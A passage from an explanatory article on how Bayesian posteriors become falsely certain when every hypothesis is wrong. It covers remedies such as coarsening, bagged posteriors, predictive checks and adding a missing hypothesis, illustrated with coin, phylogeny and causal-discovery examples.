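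They also simulated a case in which one of the three trees was true but had a very short branch between the two splits. The analysis again assumed equal rates, so every hypothesis was wrong about the rates. Each row of the table comes from 1,000 data sets.

| DNA positions | True tree has a posterior below 1% | A wrong tree has a posterior above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
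| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

The method performed worse as the data increased from 1,000 to 10,000 positions. The same could happen with causal graphs. If an investigator includes the right graph but assumes the wrong noise distribution, all the hypotheses are false, and a weak causal effect gives the true graph only a small advantage.

### Experiments that change more than they should

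The hypotheses can also be wrong about what the experiment changes. Cooper and Yoo assume that an intervention leaves the mechanisms of all other variables as they were. Suppose a trial randomly assigns people to an outdoor exercise class or a control group, and daylight improves sleep but exercise has no effect on it. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but it can't separate the effect of exercise from that of daylight. If 60% of the class and 50% of the control group sleep well, a trial of 2,000 people gives about 10 nats of evidence for an arrow from exercise to sleep that doesn't exist.

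Mascaro and Castelletti (2023), in *Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions*, give an example with traffic and air quality. Banning cars from a district sets traffic to zero. Requiring particulate filters reduces traffic and also changes how much each car pollutes. Limiting the number of cars according to the air quality at the start of the week makes that air quality a new cause of traffic. An analysis that treats all three policies as settings of the traffic level will misrepresent the second and third.

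Their method calculates a joint posterior over the causal graph, the variables that each experiment changed, and the new direct causes of those variables. Earlier methods, beginning with Eaton and Murphy in 2007, also allowed the changed variables to be unknown, but they assumed that an intervention either removes a variable's causes or only alters their influence.

This flexibility makes experiments less informative. If an intervention may have changed the variables at both ends of an arrow, it may no longer reveal the arrow's direction. Mascaro and Castelletti choose parameter priors that give equal scores to structures the data can't distinguish, so the relative posterior probabilities of those structures depend only on the hypothesis prior.

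In the earlier data on exercise and sleep, with 20 observational and 20 experimental cases, the Bayes factor for "exercise affects sleep" over "sleep affects exercise" is about 35 if the experiment changed only exercise. It falls to 5.8 if the second hypothesis also allows the assignment to have changed sleep directly. With ten times as many people in the same proportions, the two factors are about 4 × 10¹⁶ and 51. The more flexible hypothesis can fit both the observational and the experimental data perfectly, so only the penalty for its extra parameters counts against it. The Bayes factor then grows in proportion to the number of people instead of exponentially.

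### Limiting how certain the posterior can become

The fair coin offers a simple way to compare the remedies statisticians have proposed. Suppose 10,000 tosses produce 5,050 heads. Two investigators consider only two possible rates of heads, 0.4 and 0.6. One starts with a probability of 0.1 that the rate is 0.6, and the other starts with 0.9.

| Method | Posterior for 0.6, from 0.1 | From 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
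| Ordinary Bayes | Over 0.9999 | Over 0.9999 |
| Coarsened, α = 1,250 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| Coarsened, α = 50 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Bagged, with resamples of 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary Bayes, with one in a million reserved for a fair coin | Under 0.0001 | Under 0.0001 |

Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, ask whether the model produced data close to the observed data, rather than exactly these data. In practice, they raise the likelihood to the power α/(α + n), where n is the sample size, so the evidence never counts for more than α observations would. For a coin that is close to fair, they suggest α = 1/(2ε²), where ε is the error in the frequency that the investigator wants to tolerate. A tolerance of 0.02 gives α = 1,250, and a tolerance of 0.1, the actual error of both hypotheses here, gives α = 50.

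Coarsening prevents false certainty by never letting the data fully wash out the prior. As the sample grows, the posterior tends to the prior multiplied by e^(−αD) and renormalised. Miller and Dunson consider this lasting influence of the prior appropriate, since no amount of data removes the uncertainty about how the model is wrong. They also tested coarsening on a standard clustering model that sorted blood cells into types, choosing α on six data sets that an expert had sorted by hand. On six others, coarsening raised agreement with the expert from between 0.45 and 0.62 to between 0.67 and 0.998, where 1 is the maximum.

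Choosing α is difficult. If it is too small, the method misses real structure and overstates uncertainty, and if it is too large, false certainty returns. Coarsening also does not change which hypothesis fits best. With equal numbers of diary and banana-experiment days and α = 100, the Bayes factor for "migraines cause banana-eating" over the reverse approaches about 42 as the number of days grows. Investigators who gave this hypothesis prior probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 would end at 0.82 and 0.997, so they would still differ, and both would favour it even though it is false.

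The exponent that Grünwald and van Ommen proposed for their regression problem, called a learning rate, does not shrink as the sample grows. When one false hypothesis on a short list is closest to the truth, an investigator using a fixed exponent of 0.1 needs ten times as much data to become equally certain of it. The exponent therefore delays both false certainty and the point at which the data outweigh the prior.

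Bagging draws many new data sets with replacement from the original one, calculates the posterior for each and averages the results. Huggins and Miller prove in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020) that when two hypotheses are equally wrong, the averaged posterior probability of each tends to one half if the resamples keep growing, but more slowly than the original data set. This holds for any prior that gives both hypotheses positive probability. Bagging therefore restores washout in a tie without creating false certainty, whereas coarsening leaves the two investigators near their priors. If the resamples are as large as the original data set, the averaged posterior is instead equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1.

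Bagging also helps when one hypothesis has a modest advantage. In a case where the ordinary posterior overwhelmingly favours the worse hypothesis in about 1 of 50 data sets, the bagged posterior gives that hypothesis more than 90% probability in fewer than 7 of 100,000. The method requires about 100 posterior calculations instead of one, and it is slightly too cautious when a listed hypothesis is true. Bagging does not help with Cheryl's diary and the banana experiment, because one false hypothesis fits those data best. Nearly every large resample favours that hypothesis, so its average probability tends to 1.

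### Finding out that a hypothesis is missing

In a predictive check, the investigator simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. Suppose a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. A rate of 0.6 predicts about 600 heads and a rate of 0.4 about 400, each with a standard deviation of about 15, so the result is more than six standard deviations from both predictions. The check rejects both hypotheses, although the posterior may put nearly all its probability on one of them. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* reports a subtler case with an evolutionary tree of horseflies. Trees simulated from the fitted model differed slightly in shape from the estimated ones, which revealed a fault in the model even though its parameter estimates had passed tests on simulated data.

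A check only gives a warning. It doesn't change the posterior or supply the missing hypothesis, and it can't detect an error that leaves the predictions right. For example, the hypothesis "migraines cause banana-eating" passes every check on the diary and the banana experiment.

If the investigator can say what the missing hypothesis is, the most effective remedy is to give it some prior probability. In the coin example, a prior probability of one in a million for a fair coin is enough for both investigators to become certain of the truth. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, use a similar construction as a warning. Moving an arbitrarily small amount of prior probability onto the true distribution barely changes the prior, but the old and new priors lead to posteriors that never converge, because only the new prior gives the true distribution any probability.

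Biologists could likewise add the tree in which all lineages split at once. Yang and Zhu report that this resolves the paradox for data simulated from such a tree. But they note that a simultaneous split may be biologically implausible and that the posterior becomes extremely sensitive to the prior. Adding the tree also doesn't correct the assumption of equal rates.

When nobody can name the missing hypothesis, an investigator can use a very flexible model in its place. *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* weights each simple model by how close it comes to such a reference model. These weights depend less on the prior than ordinary posterior probabilities do. However, there is no agreed general solution. The blog post *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024) points out that statisticians are usually content with ordinary Bayesian inference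 for continuous parameters but not for a choice between separate models, even though either kind of problem can be rewritten as the other.

For Cheryl, the flexible model could give each kind of day its own rates of bananas and migraines. With only the diary and the banana experiment, the Bayes factor would favor "migraines cause banana-eating", which fits equally well with fewer parameters, and would grow in proportion to the number of days. Once the investigator also experimented on migraines, the flexible model would overtake both causal directions within a few hundred days of each kind. That would show that something was missing, but the investigator would still have to think of the potassium.
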